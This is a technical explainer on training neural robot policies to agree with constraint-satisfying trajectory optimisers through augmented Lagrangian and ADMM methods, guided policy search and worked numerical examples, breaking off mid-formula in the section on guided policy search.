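# Making learned robot policies agree with constraint-satisfying trajectory optimisers: multiplier methods, guarantees and limits

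## Why make a learned robot policy agree with a trajectory optimiser?

Trajectory optimisation is a family of numerical methods for planning a robot's motion. Given equations for how the robot moves, a task and a list of limits, a solver searches for the motion that does the task and stays within the limits while minimising a cost function. This search takes time, which a moving robot often lacks. A neural network that maps the robot's situation directly to motor commands computes them almost instantly, but its design doesn't ensure that the robot avoids obstacles. Since the early 2010s, roboticists have worked on ways to combine the two. The network learns from the solver's plans, and training adjusts both the plans and the network until they produce the same commands. The mathematics comes from the augmented Lagrangian (1969) and the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM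 (1976).

### One arm, one target, one obstacle

Take an arm with seven joints whose hand must reach a target on the far side of an obstacle. Its state x consists of seven joint angles and seven joint speeds, 14 numbers that describe the arm at one instant. The control u consists of seven motor torques. A dynamics model f predicts the next state from the present state and control:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

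A cost ℓ(x, u) scores each instant, for example by the distance from hand to target plus a small penalty for effort. A control constraint limits the commands, since no motor can deliver more than its maximum torque. State constraints limit where those commands lead, so that no part of the arm enters the obstacle and no joint bends past its stop. Any controller can respect the torque limit if its designer clips the output. Avoiding the obstacle is harder, because whether a torque applied now ends in a collision half a second later depends on the dynamics and on every control in between. The inequality g(x, u) ≤ 0 expresses both kinds of constraint.

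A trajectory optimiser takes a starting state and solves

minimise Σₜ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) over the controls u₀, u₁, …, subject to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ) and g(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t.

The answer is a plan for only that start and target. Engineers turn such plans into a controller with model predictive control (MPC), which solves the problem from the current state, applies only the first control, measures where the arm went, and solves again.

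### How slow is too slow?

*Diffusion-Based Approximate MPC* (Marquez Julbe, Nubert and colleagues, 2025) used a seven-joint KUKA arm much like the one above, but commanded joint speeds rather than torques. The optimiser planned 20 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead. Each solve took 47.5 milliseconds on average, and one in twenty took more than 65 milliseconds. On the real arm the optimiser could run only ten times a second, and the hand overshot its targets. The neural networks in the comparison ran 250 times a second, which leaves 4 milliseconds per command, about a twelfth of the optimiser's average solve time.

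A car allows more time for planning. In *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026) replanned for a simulated car at 10 Hz, or once every 100 milliseconds. An ordinary plan took about 3 to 4 milliseconds when the car braked for pedestrians and 22 to 30 when it steered around obstacles. Obstacles can multiply the work because a path may pass each of them on either side. The reference planner in Lee's *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) solves a separate problem for every combination of sides, which makes sixteen problems for four obstacles. It needed 35.5 milliseconds per control period on sixteen parallel threads. These times are far shorter than the "minutes and hours" that Mordatch and Todorov gave in *Combining the benefits of function approximation and trajectory optimization* (2014) for complex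 movements solved without a good starting guess. Whether an optimiser is too slow therefore depends on the robot, control rate and processor, and for some robots it is now fast enough.

A policy π(x; θ) replaces the search with a fixed calculation, so there is no iteration that might fail to converge. *Enforcing the consensus between Trajectory Optimization and Policy Learning* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2022) uses networks with two hidden layers of 256 units, which for the seven-joint arm means roughly 71,000 multiplications per command. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) reports 3.8 microseconds per evaluation for a network of similar size. A network can also take in camera or force readings, which Le Lidec and colleagues consider technically difficult for an optimiser.

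### Where plain imitation fails

The obvious way to get such a policy is to run the optimiser offline from many starting states, store the states and controls, and fit the network to them once by least squares:

minimise Σ ½‖uₜ − π(xₜ; θ)‖² over the weights θ, summed over all stored plans and steps.

This is plain imitation. The optimiser runs first and gets no feedback from the network, which causes two problems.

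**The network may be unable to reproduce the optimiser's plans.** One simple cause is a mismatch in torque limits. Le Lidec and colleagues observe that earlier methods often left these limits out of the optimiser and enforced them only in the network, through a squashing function on its last layer. The optimiser can then return torques above the limit, and no choice of weights will let the network match them.

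A subtler cause is that the optimiser may have several equally good answers. If the arm can pass the obstacle on the left or on the right, and the stored plans contain both, least squares fits their average, which goes through the middle, where the obstacle is. Milios and colleagues show the same effect in a simple problem. The state x is a single number, the next state is x² − u², and the cost is the sum of the two squared states. Both u = x and u = −x bring the next state to zero. They trained a network on solutions picked at random from the two, and it learned to output roughly 0 for every x, which is neither answer. The network was large enough to represent either solution, and increasing the number of samples from 50 to 10,000 did not help.

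The same thing happens on robots. Milios and colleagues simulated a robot driving around a round obstacle. Under a network trained by plain imitation, the robot was inside the obstacle at 861 time steps over 500 runs. With a network of the same design, trained on an estimate of each control's future cost instead of on the controls themselves, this fell to 108. On the simulated KUKA arm, Marquez Julbe and colleagues found that the least-squares network reached its target in 10 per cent of trials, compared with 93 per cent for the MPC it copied.

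Mordatch and Todorov also point out that, early in training, a network is not yet good enough to use complex optimal trajectories, even if they are correct.

**Small errors carry the robot to states the policy was not trained on.** Ordinary statistical learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this assumption fails in control, because what the policy observes next depends on its earlier actions. A slightly wrong torque puts the arm slightly off the stored path, where the network has less training data, so its next torque is likely to be worse.

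Suppose a policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each of H steps and never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step t then spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss grows like εH², and doubling the task's length makes the loss about four times as large. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives this argument and also proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the squared term.

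That analysis suits discrete choices, where an action is either right or wrong, but a learned torque is almost always slightly wrong. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore calls the settings behind the milder results ill-suited to continuous control. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), errors in continuous control can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the robot's own dynamics are stable, because of the feedback loop between the dynamics and the imperfect policy. Mordatch and Todorov had seen something consistent with this in a simulated rolling ball. Their plainly trained network matched the target controls very well, but the slope of its output with respect to the state, which governs how a controller reacts to being slightly off course,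 was erratic. Exponential growth is a worst case. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also finds that data with good coverage of the state space avoids it, and offers preliminary evidence that richer policy classes may too.

### The joint problem

The alternative is to stop treating the plans as fixed. If the network cannot follow the cheapest path around the obstacle, perhaps it can follow a slightly dearer one, and the optimiser should look for that. Le Lidec and colleagues write this as a single problem over plans and weights together:

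minimise the average of Σₜ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) over the controls u and the weights θ, subject to

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), g(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0 and uₜ = π(xₜ; θ) at every step t.

The average is over tasks, which differ in their starting states and targets. In practice it is taken over a sample of N tasks, each with its own plan, and all N plans share one network. The last condition is the agreement constraint. Mordatch and Todorov had used a looser version that added the squared disagreement as another cost term, to be traded off against the others. Le Lidec and colleagues object that this shifts the solution away from the one the task calls for.

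Keeping u as a separate variable lets the optimiser use sensible trajectories while the network is still poor. It also splits the task into trajectory optimisation and regression, which people already know how to solve. If we instead substituted the policy for u everywhere and optimised θ directly, every trajectory considered during training would have to come from the network, even while it is half-trained and drives the arm into the obstacle.

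If a policy agrees exactly with a plan, its rollout, the trajectory it produces when it is in control, satisfies every constraint the plan satisfies. When both start from the same state, the policy's first control equals the plan's, so the model predicts the same next state. The controls agree again there, and so on to the end, which makes the rollout identical to the plan. This holds only for that starting state and only in the model. If any disagreement remains, the rollout drifts from the plan and errors compound as described above.

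The standard tools for imposing such a constraint can be written as four formulas. In these, c(z) is the cost to minimise and h(z) = 0 is the constraint, where z comprises u and θ, and h is the disagreement u − π(x; θ).

A *Lagrange multiplier* λ attaches a price to the violation, so that the minimisation works on

c(z) + λᵀh(z).

With the right multiplier λ, the minimum satisfies the constraint. A method that starts from a wrong value of λ corrects it step by step, raising or lowering it according to the remaining violation.

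A *quadratic penalty* charges for the square of the violation, with a weight μ:

c(z) + (μ/2)‖h(z)‖².

This is simple, but it usually leaves some constraint violation at any finite μ, because the squared penalty is too weak to outweigh the objective when the violation is small.

The *augmented Lagrangian*, which Boyd, in *Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers*, traces to Hestenes and Powell in 1969, uses both:

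L(z, λ) = c(z) + λᵀh(z) + (μ/2)‖h(z)‖².

As lecture notes by Davenport, Egerstedt and Romberg (2021) explain, the squared term makes convergence much better than with multipliers alone, but it ties the variables together so that the problem no longer splits into parts. *ADMM* gets the split back by taking turns:

u ← argmin over u of L(u, θ, λ); then θ ← argmin over θ of L(u, θ, λ); then λ ← λ + μ(u − π(x; θ)).

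The first step is trajectory optimisation with extra cost terms, the second is regression, and the third updates the multipliers. Boyd's convergence result assumes convex costs and linear constraints, and a neural network does not satisfy these assumptions.

Multipliers can also enforce the robot's own limits, g(x, u) ≤ 0, inside the planner. Phiquepal and Toussaint use two sets of multipliers at once, one to keep their car clear of obstacles and another to make the branches of a plan share their first second. Because multipliers can enforce both kinds of constraint, it helps to check which kind a paper means when it reports that "the constraints" have converged.

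### Three claims to keep apart

People who say that such a method "satisfies constraints" may mean that the plan is safe, that the policy matches the plan, or that the robot is safe, and evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

Calling the optimiser's plan safe means that the planned states and controls respect the limits, according to the model, at the instants the planner checks. For the KUKA arm, those instants were 0.1 seconds apart, and a joint at its speed limit of 2.3 radians per second turns about 13 degrees between checks. Some planners, including the one used by Milios and colleagues, also allow a state limit to be violated for a large penalty.

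*The policy matches the plan* means that the residual, the disagreement left after training, is small at the training states. This measures how well the regression fits, not whether the policy is safe. A policy can match an unsafe plan perfectly, or have a small average residual but make its largest errors right beside an obstacle.

*The robot is safe* means that the physical arm stays within its real limits when the policy drives it from whatever state it is in. The policy must therefore handle new starting states, accumulated drift and everything the model leaves out, unless something else intervenes, such as a safety filter that checks commands as the robot runs.

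The KUKA experiments show that a policy can match the MPC on task success and still violate constraints more often. Marquez Julbe and colleagues added a spherical obstacle of 20 centimetres radius and counted the runs in which the arm entered it by no more than 2 millimetres. In simulation, the MPC met this limit in every run and its least-squares copy in 80 per cent. Their own network, which samples from the range of good solutions instead of averaging them, met it in 88.5 per cent of runs in simulation and 81 per cent on the physical arm. Yet in the tests without that obstacle, the network had reached its targets slightly more often than the MPC, so it would have seemed the better controller if judged on task success alone. A safe plan does not guarantee safe motion even when no network is involved. The MPC overshot on the real arm, which Marquez Julbe and colleagues attribute to its slow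 update rate, and they say this could have made the arm collide with itself.

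## How do multipliers force the two to agree?

In ADMM, each multiplier is a running total of the disagreement between optimiser and policy at one training state, scaled by the penalty weight μ. In the next round, this total shifts the optimiser's control and the policy's output towards each other. The total, and therefore the shift, keeps changing as long as any disagreement remains.

### One round of training

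Le Lidec and colleagues call their 2022 algorithm PLAL. It draws its N training tasks at random and keeps them throughout. At step t of a task, the plan has state xₜ and control uₜ, and its disagreement with the policy is

rₜ = uₜ − π(xₜ; θ).

Each rₜ has its own multiplier λₜ, with one entry per motor. A hundred tasks of 20 steps on a seven-joint arm would need 14,000 such entries. The augmented Lagrangian adds everything up:

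L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ [ λₜᵀrₜ + (μ/2)‖rₜ‖² ],

where both sums run over all tasks and all time steps. The task cost is an average over tasks and the disagreement terms are a sum, so the same μ presses harder on each plan when there are more tasks.

Completing the square makes the bracket easier to read:

λᵀr + (μ/2)‖r‖² = (μ/2)‖r + λ/μ‖² − ‖λ‖²/(2μ).

The last term contains neither the plan nor the weights, so it drops out of both minimisations. That leaves a squared distance in which the disagreement is shifted by λ/μ. If the multipliers start at zero and μ stays constant, λ/μ is the sum of all the disagreements so far.

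The optimiser moves first. With the weights and multipliers fixed, it solves for each task

minimise (1/N) Σₜ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) + (μ/2) Σₜ ‖uₜ − (π(xₜ; θ) − λₜ/μ)‖²

subject to the dynamics and the limits g(xₜ, uₜ) ≤ 0. This is the original planning problem plus a charge for straying from a target near the policy's output. If the plan's control has been above the policy's output in round after round, λₜ is positive and the target lies below that output, which pulls the control down harder than the penalty alone would. The plan gets worse at the task and easier for the network to copy. The tasks don't interact in this step, so a computer can solve them in parallel. Le Lidec and colleagues use solvers of the differential dynamic programming (DDP) type. These improve a plan by working backwards from its last step to find a correction for each control, then simulating the corrected plan forwards.

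The regression step then holds the plans fixed and solves

minimise Σ ‖(uₜ + λₜ/μ) − π(xₜ; θ)‖² over the weights θ.

This is the same least-squares problem as plain imitation, except for the targets. Where the network's output has repeatedly been too low, its target is now above the optimiser's control, and where the output has been too high, the target is below it. PLAL's formula shifts each sample's target and leaves its weight unchanged, although Mordatch and Todorov describe multipliers as giving more weight to regions where the policy makes consistent errors.

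Finally, the algorithm updates every multiplier:

λₜ ← λₜ + μ(uₜ − π(xₜ; θ)).

For linear constraints, Boyd derives the reason for using μ itself as the step size. When the regression has reached its minimum, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero. For a network, this means that the sum of (∂π/∂θ)ᵀ(λₜ + μrₜ) over all samples is zero. Because λₜ + μrₜ is exactly the updated multiplier, the multipliers' contributions to the weight gradient sum to zero after each update, which is one of the conditions for a solution of the joint problem. The remaining rounds have to bring the disagreement to zero and let the plans converge.

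### An example with two states and one weight

A problem small enough to solve by hand shows what these steps do. The policy is π(x; θ) = θx, with a single weight. There are two training states, x = 1 and x = 2, and no dynamics. The cost, here a plain sum, is

½(u₁ − 1)² + ½(u₂ − 2)²,

and neither control may exceed 1.

The optimiser alone chooses u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 1, at a cost of 0.5. Plain imitation fits θ to these two controls by least squares:

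θ = (1·1 + 2·1)/(1² + 2²) = 0.6.

The policy's output is then 0.6 at x = 1 and 1.2 at x = 2. The second value breaks the limit, although both training examples satisfied it. The policy's cost is 0.40, less than the optimiser's 0.5, so comparing cost alone would rank the policy above the optimiser even though the policy breaks the limit.

A policy of this form satisfies the constraint only if 2θ ≤ 1. The best choice is θ = 0.5, which outputs 0.5 and 1 and gives an objective value of 0.625. This is 0.125 higher than the optimiser's value because the plan must be one that a single weight can reproduce.

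Start ADMM from the plain-imitation policy, with θ = 0.6, μ = 1 and both multipliers at zero. At x = 1 the optimiser minimises

½(u₁ − 1)² + ½(u₁ − 0.6)²,

and the minimum is halfway between 1 and 0.6, at u₁ = 0.8. At x = 2 the corresponding midpoint lies between 2 and 1.2, at 1.6. The limit forbids this, so the optimiser takes the nearest legal value, u₂ = 1.

The regression step fits the policy to 0.8 and 1:

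θ = (1·0.8 + 2·1)/5 = 0.56.

The output at x = 2 falls from 1.2 to 1.12. The multipliers become

λ₁ = 0 + 1·(0.8 − 0.56) = 0.24 and λ₂ = 0 + 1·(1 − 1.12) = −0.12.

Since ∂π/∂θ = x in this example, the pulls on the weight are 1 × 0.24 and 2 × (−0.12), and they do cancel.

The multipliers begin to affect the result in the second round. The optimiser's target at x = 1 is now 0.56 − 0.24 = 0.32, well below the policy's output there, and the midpoint between 1 and 0.32 is 0.66. At x = 2 the limit again holds the control at 1. The regression targets are 0.66 + 0.24 = 0.90 and 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, so θ = (0.90 + 2·0.88)/5 = 0.532 and the policy's output at x = 2 drops to 1.064.

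| Round | Optimiser's u₁ | Optimiser's u₂ | θ (policy output at x = 1) | Policy output at x = 2 | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.24 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.532 | 1.064 | 0.368 | −0.184 |
| 3 | 0.582 | 1 | 0.516 | 1.033 | 0.434 | −0.217 |
| 4 | 0.541 | 1 | 0.508 | 1.017 | 0.467 | −0.233 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

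The policy violates the constraint at x = 2, but the optimiser's control changes only at x = 1, where nothing was wrong with it. The policy has one weight, so it can lower its output at x = 2 only by lowering it at x = 1 too, and the multipliers shift the plan at x = 1 to match. In the limit, the regression targets are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at x = 1 and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 at x = 2. Neither target is the control that the policy should produce, but the least-squares fit to them gives the correct outputs of exactly 0.5 and 1.

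The policy's excess over the limit roughly halves in each round and is about 0.0003 after ten, but it stays above zero after any finite number of rounds. The optimiser's controls respect the limit from the first round onwards, so checking only those controls would miss the policy's violation.

### Why a penalty alone stops short

Suppose the multipliers stay at zero and only the squared penalty remains. Alternating between the two minimisations still settles down, at the point where

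u₁ = (1 + μθ)/(1 + μ) and θ = (u₁ + 2)/5.

Solving these two equations gives θ = (3 + 2μ)/(5 + 4μ). The policy's output at x = 2 exceeds the limit by 1/(5 + 4μ). For μ = 1, 10 and 100, the output is 1.111, 1.022 and 1.0025, and further rounds don't improve it.

This is because, at the solution we want, u₁ = 0.5, the optimiser could still lower its task cost by raising u₁, at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The penalty can't balance that slope there, because its own slope falls to zero as the disagreement does. A multiplier of 0.5 balances it with no disagreement. Phiquepal and Toussaint describe constrained optimisation in general in the same way, with the "forces" from the cost and the constraints reaching equilibrium at the solution.

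*Online Trajectory Planning Through Combined Trajectory Optimization and Function Approximation* (Duburcq, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier algorithm, developed for Atalante, an exoskeleton that walks with its wearer. The network takes a description of the task, such as a step length and speed for a walking robot, and predicts a whole sequence of states and its duration rather than motor commands. A conventional controller then tracks that sequence. During training, the optimised sequence must equal the predicted one, and a multiplier for each task accumulates the prediction error. A simpler variant leaves the multipliers at zero. Its error vanishes only if the penalty weight grows without bound, and Duburcq and colleagues warn that a large enough weight makes the optimisation numerically impossible to solve.

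They see no need to impose the task's constraints on the regression, because the predictions satisfy those constraints in the limit as the fitting error goes to zero. The two-state example is consistent with this, but it also shows that constraint satisfaction depends heavily on reaching that limit.

Le Lidec and colleagues also propose projected DDP, an algorithm with neither penalty nor multipliers. It uses a rollout of the current policy as the optimiser's initial guess, solves the unmodified planning problem, fits the network to the result and repeats. The policy can influence the plan only through that guess. This may be enough to decide whether the arm passes an obstacle on the left or the right, since a solver tends to stay on the side where it starts. It would not help in the two-state example, which has only one optimal plan. The optimiser would return (1, 1) from any starting guess,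 and the regression would give θ = 0.6 every time.

### Limits inside the optimiser's step

In the example, respecting the limit meant cutting 1.6 down to 1. Obstacle limits on an arm depend on the whole motion, so they need a more general method. *Constrained Differential Dynamic Programming* (Jallet, Bambade and colleagues, 2022) builds an augmented Lagrangian into the backward pass of DDP. The resulting solver accepts both equality and inequality constraints.

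An inequality needs a slightly different multiplier from an equality. Phiquepal and Toussaint give its update, here with ν for the multiplier on a limit, as

ν ← max(0, ν + μ g(x, u)),

and apply the squared penalty only where the plan violates the limit. Because ν can't become negative, it can push the arm out of an obstacle but can't draw the arm towards one. In the two-state example, the limit at x = 2 would have a multiplier of 1.25 at the solution. The task cost pulls u₂ upwards with strength 1, the agreement multiplier adds 0.25 because the policy's output has been too high in every round, and ν cancels both.

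PLAL doesn't rely on agreement to enforce torque limits, because a squashing function on the network's last layer keeps the output within them whatever the weights are. The optimiser obeys the same torque limits, which avoids the mismatch that affected earlier methods. The policy in the example has no such layer, but clipping its output at 1 would have kept it within the limit from the start. Limits on the state, such as obstacles, constrain the policy only to the extent that it agrees with the plan.

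PLAL nests one constrained problem inside another: each round includes a full constrained solve for every task, and the agreement multipliers change only between these solves. Phiquepal and Toussaint argue against this arrangement. In their car planner the branches of a plan, not a plan and a network, have to agree, and they consider it inefficient to satisfy every limit strictly before the branches have reached consensus. Their solver instead enforces the limits and the consensus gradually and together. The price is that early plans can be illegal. If the two-state example treated its limit this way, again with a penalty weight of 1, the optimiser's first choice at x = 2 would minimise

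½(u₂ − 2)² + ½(u₂ − 1.2)² + ½(u₂ − 1)²

for controls above the limit, and the answer is 1.4. With nested solves, an engineer who stops training early at least has legal plans, even if the policy doesn't match them yet. With the combined method, early stopping can leave the plan itself in violation.

### Fitting error as a cost

The looser formulation of Mordatch and Todorov, which treats the fitting error as one more cost, also relies on ADMM, but with the multipliers in a different place. Written out, the objective is

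minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) + Σ ½‖π(xₜ; θ) − uₜ‖²

over the plans and the weights, subject to the dynamics.

To split the problem into manageable parts, they make two copies of every trajectory. One copy has to follow the dynamics and do well at the task. The other has to be easy for the policy to reproduce. Multipliers then force the two copies to become equal. Each round has four steps:

1. Optimise the dynamic copy, with squared penalties that draw it towards the other copy.
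2. Fit the network to the states and controls of the reproducible copy.
3. Move the reproducible copy to a compromise between the network's output and the dynamic copy.
4. Add the remaining difference between the copies to the multipliers.

A multiplier removes only the disagreement in its own constraint. Once this procedure converges, the two copies coincide, but the policy may still differ from both, because a small fitting error can be worth accepting for a lower task cost. If we put the two-state problem into this form, with the limit included and equal weight on task cost and fitting error, the objective matches that of a pure penalty with μ = 1. At its minimum, the policy outputs 1.111 for x = 2. More rounds of ADMM would only bring the result closer to that minimum.

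PLAL makes uₜ = π(xₜ; θ) the constraint, so the multipliers act directly on the gap between plan and policy. Duburcq and colleagues likewise object that the earlier formulation cannot cancel the fitting error. The earlier, softer formulation does have the advantage that it can always trade fitting error for task cost, whereas a hard equality may have no solution if no policy weights can reproduce a feasible plan.

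### Separate copies of the state

Trajectory copies also solve a computational problem, which is why Le Lidec and colleagues use them in a variant of PLAL. In the optimiser's step, the penalty compares uₜ with π(xₜ; θ), and xₜ depends on all the earlier controls. Changing the torque at step 3 changes the states from step 4 onwards, and therefore the policy's outputs. To find a good correction, the solver then needs the network's derivative ∂π/∂x at every state of the plan. For the seven-joint arm, this is a 7 × 14 matrix per time step, which the solver must recompute whenever the plan changes.

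Mordatch and Todorov also objected to using these derivatives because the derivatives can be erratic. An optimiser that follows them may steer the plan into states where the network has no training data.

The remedy is to give the policy its own copy yₜ of each state and to replace the single agreement constraint with two:

uₜ = π(yₜ; θ) and yₜ = xₜ.

The second constraint has its own multipliers γₜ, with 14 entries per time step for the arm. While the optimiser works, yₜ and π(yₜ; θ) are fixed numbers, and the extra terms in its cost are simply

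(μ/2)‖uₜ − (π(yₜ; θ) − λₜ/μ)‖² + (μ/2)‖xₜ − (yₜ − γₜ/μ)‖².

Most trajectory optimisers can handle squared distances to fixed targets, and none of this requires differentiating the network. The algorithm then updates γₜ ← γₜ + μ(xₜ − yₜ). Le Lidec and colleagues call this a multiple-shooting formulation, after a trajectory optimisation method that treats the states at several points along a path as separate unknowns and closes the gaps between them as it converges.

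The network is still part of the problem, because the method must still choose yₜ. Mordatch and Todorov choose it in their third step by solving a small minimisation for each sample. They note that their method doesn't require the policy to be differentiable or even continuous.

Their solver suits the extra terms because it is a direct method, which searches over the sequence of states and then works out the controls needed to produce it. The target states can therefore serve as its initial guess. A DDP solver starts from a sequence of controls instead, and the motion these produce may quickly diverge from the target. With either solver, each round can start from the previous round's plans, which saves much of the computation.

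With separate copies, both the states and the controls must be brought into agreement. Until yₜ equals xₜ, the policy may reproduce the right control at a slightly wrong state. Le Lidec and colleagues report that the copies made the optimiser's phase about five times faster, but that training could need more simulator calls. They suspect that the choice of μ matters more.

### Matching the slope as well as the value

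Perfect agreement at the training states does not determine how the policy behaves between them. In the two-state example, θ = 0.5 gives the policy 0.5x. A more flexible policy could output 0.5x + 5 sin(πx). The sine is zero at x = 1 and x = 2, so both residuals remain zero. But at x = 2.01 this policy outputs about 1.16, where 0.5x gives 1.005. A robot is almost never exactly in a training state, so the policy's slope matters as well as its value.

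The optimiser can supply the missing information. A DDP solver computes not only the controls uₜ but also feedback gains Kₜ, which say how the control should change if the state is slightly off the plan. For the arm, Kₜ is a 7 × 14 matrix, the same shape as the network's derivative ∂π/∂x. Le Lidec and colleagues add the difference between the two to the regression loss:

½ Σ ‖Kₜ − ∂π/∂x(xₜ; θ)‖².

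Training a network on derivatives as well as values goes by the name of Sobolev training. Mordatch and Todorov had used the same idea under an older name, tangent propagation. Their direct solver doesn't produce gains as a by-product, so they derived them by asking how the optimal trajectory changes when its first state changes. Near the optimum, they approximate the cost of a trajectory X, all its states stacked into one vector, by ½XᵀAX + bᵀX. The condition EᵀX = c fixes the first state at c. The solution of this problem changes with c at the rate

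∂X*/∂c = A⁻¹E(EᵀA⁻¹E)⁻¹.

The equations that recover controls from states then turn this into a change in the control at each step.

Matching all of ∂π/∂x during training takes a lot of computation. Automatic differentiation computes the derivative of one output at a time, so seven motor torques need seven backward passes through the network before the training algorithm can differentiate the result with respect to the weights. Le Lidec and colleagues need only one of these passes because they draw a random unit vector v in the space of controls and compare only vᵀKₜ with the derivative of vᵀπ. Averaged over all directions, the squared difference is one seventh of the full squared difference, so minimising this average also minimises the full difference, with a fraction of the computation.

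Neither algorithm attaches multipliers to the slopes. Gain matching is a soft cost in the regression, so the network may not match the gains fully. Agreement on the controls is still a hard constraint, and the multipliers continue to close the gap there. Boyd's consensus form of ADMM allows an extra cost on the shared variable, in this case the weights, and Le Lidec and colleagues interpret the gain term as such a cost. It affects which of the agreeing policies training selects.

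### Why the training tasks stay fixed

PLAL and the method of Mordatch and Todorov both draw their tasks once, because each multiplier depends on the history of one sample and can't be reused for another. They therefore don't use the new starting states that a simulator could supply in every round, although fresh data usually benefits machine learning.

The two-state example shows what a fresh sample would do. Suppose training has converged, with θ = 0.5, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = −0.25. Now replace the sample at x = 2 with a new one, which happens to have the same state but no history, so that λ₂ = 0. The optimiser again returns 0.5 and 1. The regression targets are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at x = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1 at x = 2, and the fit is

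θ = (1·1 + 2·1)/5 = 0.6.

One round has returned the policy to plain imitation, with its illegal output of 1.2, even though the new sample was identical to the old one.

Le Lidec and colleagues leave to future work the problem of changing samples without losing progress, and Mordatch and Todorov suggest adapting stochastic versions of ADMM. Projected DDP has no multipliers to lose, so it can draw new tasks at any time, but it also lacks the mechanism that brought θ down to 0.5.

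Training on a fixed set of tasks also restricts where agreement holds. In the example, the converged policy satisfies the limit at both training states, but at x = 3, which was not a training state, it outputs 1.5 and no multiplier corrects it.

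## How does guided policy search enforce agreement between probability distributions?

In the methods described so far, the optimiser and the policy each produce one control per state, and training makes the two equal. In guided policy search, which Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun introduced in 2013, both produce a probability distribution over controls, and training brings the distributions together. One side, called the teacher, works out good controls for each task. It can be a trajectory optimiser with a known model, or it can fit a rough dynamics model to the robot's own movements, so the method can work without equations for the robot and the objects it touches.

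### Measuring the disagreement

For the seven-joint arm, a Gaussian policy π(u | x; θ) draws torques from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean m(x; θ), and the covariance is a 7 × 7 matrix Σ. The usual teacher p(u | x) is also Gaussian, with mean aₜ(x) = Kₜx + kₜ and covariance Cₜ, so it follows one planned motion with linear feedback and noise. Each teacher handles one starting condition, while the network has to handle all of them.

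The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are:

D(p‖π) = Eₚ[log p(u) − log π(u)],

where Eₚ is the average over controls drawn from p. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. For two Gaussians over d motors it equals

D(p‖π) = ½ [ (a − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − m) + tr(Σ⁻¹C) − d + ln(|Σ|/|C|) ].

The first term compares the means and the others compare the spreads. If both distributions have the same spread σ in every direction, only ‖a − m‖²/(2σ²) remains, which is the squared disagreement from the deterministic methods, weighted by 1/σ². *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses this simplification to turn a KL limit at every state into a limit on the distance between mean actions.

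Suppose the mean torques for one motor differ by 0.2. The divergence is 2 if both standard deviations are 0.1 but only 0.125 if both are 0.4, so the same gap counts for less when both controllers are noisier. The order of the distributions also matters. If the means are equal but the teacher p has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the policy π has one of 0.4, D(p‖π) is about 0.9. D(π‖p) is about 6.1, because the policy often produces torques that the teacher would almost never produce.

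### One round of training

Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, based their version of guided policy search on Bregman ADMM, a variant of ADMM that can replace the squared penalty with a measure such as the KL divergence. Requiring p(u | x) = π(u | x; θ) for every state and control would need infinitely many multipliers, so they require only that the two mean controls agree at each time step, on average over the states that the teacher visits. For the arm, the multiplier λₜ then has seven entries per time step.

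With the same sign convention as for PLAL, the teacher first solves

minimise Σₜ Eₚ[ ℓ(xₜ, uₜ) + λₜᵀuₜ + μₜ D(p(u | xₜ)‖π(u | xₜ; θ)) ] over the teacher's gains, offsets and covariances.

The supervised step then holds the teacher fixed and solves

minimise Σₜ Eₚ[ μₜ D(π(u | xₜ; θ)‖p(u | xₜ)) − λₜᵀm(xₜ; θ) ] over the weights θ.

Finally, the algorithm updates the multipliers:

λₜ ← λₜ + αμₜ × (teacher's average control − policy's average control),

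with α = 0.1, which Levine and colleagues found more stable than a full step.

For Gaussians, the supervised step is again least squares. The target for the network's mean is aₜ(x) + Cₜλₜ/μₜ, which is the same shift by λ/μ as before, scaled by the teacher's covariance. The squared error is weighted by Cₜ⁻¹, which equals the curvature of the teacher's cost-to-go, the expected cost from that point to the end of the task. A torque error therefore counts more when it would do more harm to the rest of the task.

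Averaging over states weakens the constraint. If the policy's torque is 0.1 too high in half of the visited states and 0.1 too low in the other half, the average disagreement is zero and the multiplier doesn't change. Only the KL penalty acts on these errors, and a penalty alone usually leaves some disagreement. Levine and colleagues admit that the simplification is "quite drastic", but they found it more stable than constraining the spreads as well. The simplification also has a practical advantage over PLAL, which ties each multiplier to a single sample. Guided policy search ties each multiplier to a time step of a starting condition, so the robot can collect new trajectories in every round as long as the starting conditions stay the same.

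The penalty weights μₜ also differ between time steps. They start at 0.01, and after each round the algorithm doubles μₜ where the divergence is above average and halves it where the divergence is at least two standard deviations below average. If the weights rise too fast, the teacher and policy stay so close to each other that the teacher can hardly improve at the task.

When the dynamics are unknown, the robot runs each teacher's controller a few times and records what happens. Linear regression then fits a local model,

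xₜ₊₁ ≈ Aₜxₜ + Bₜuₜ + cₜ,

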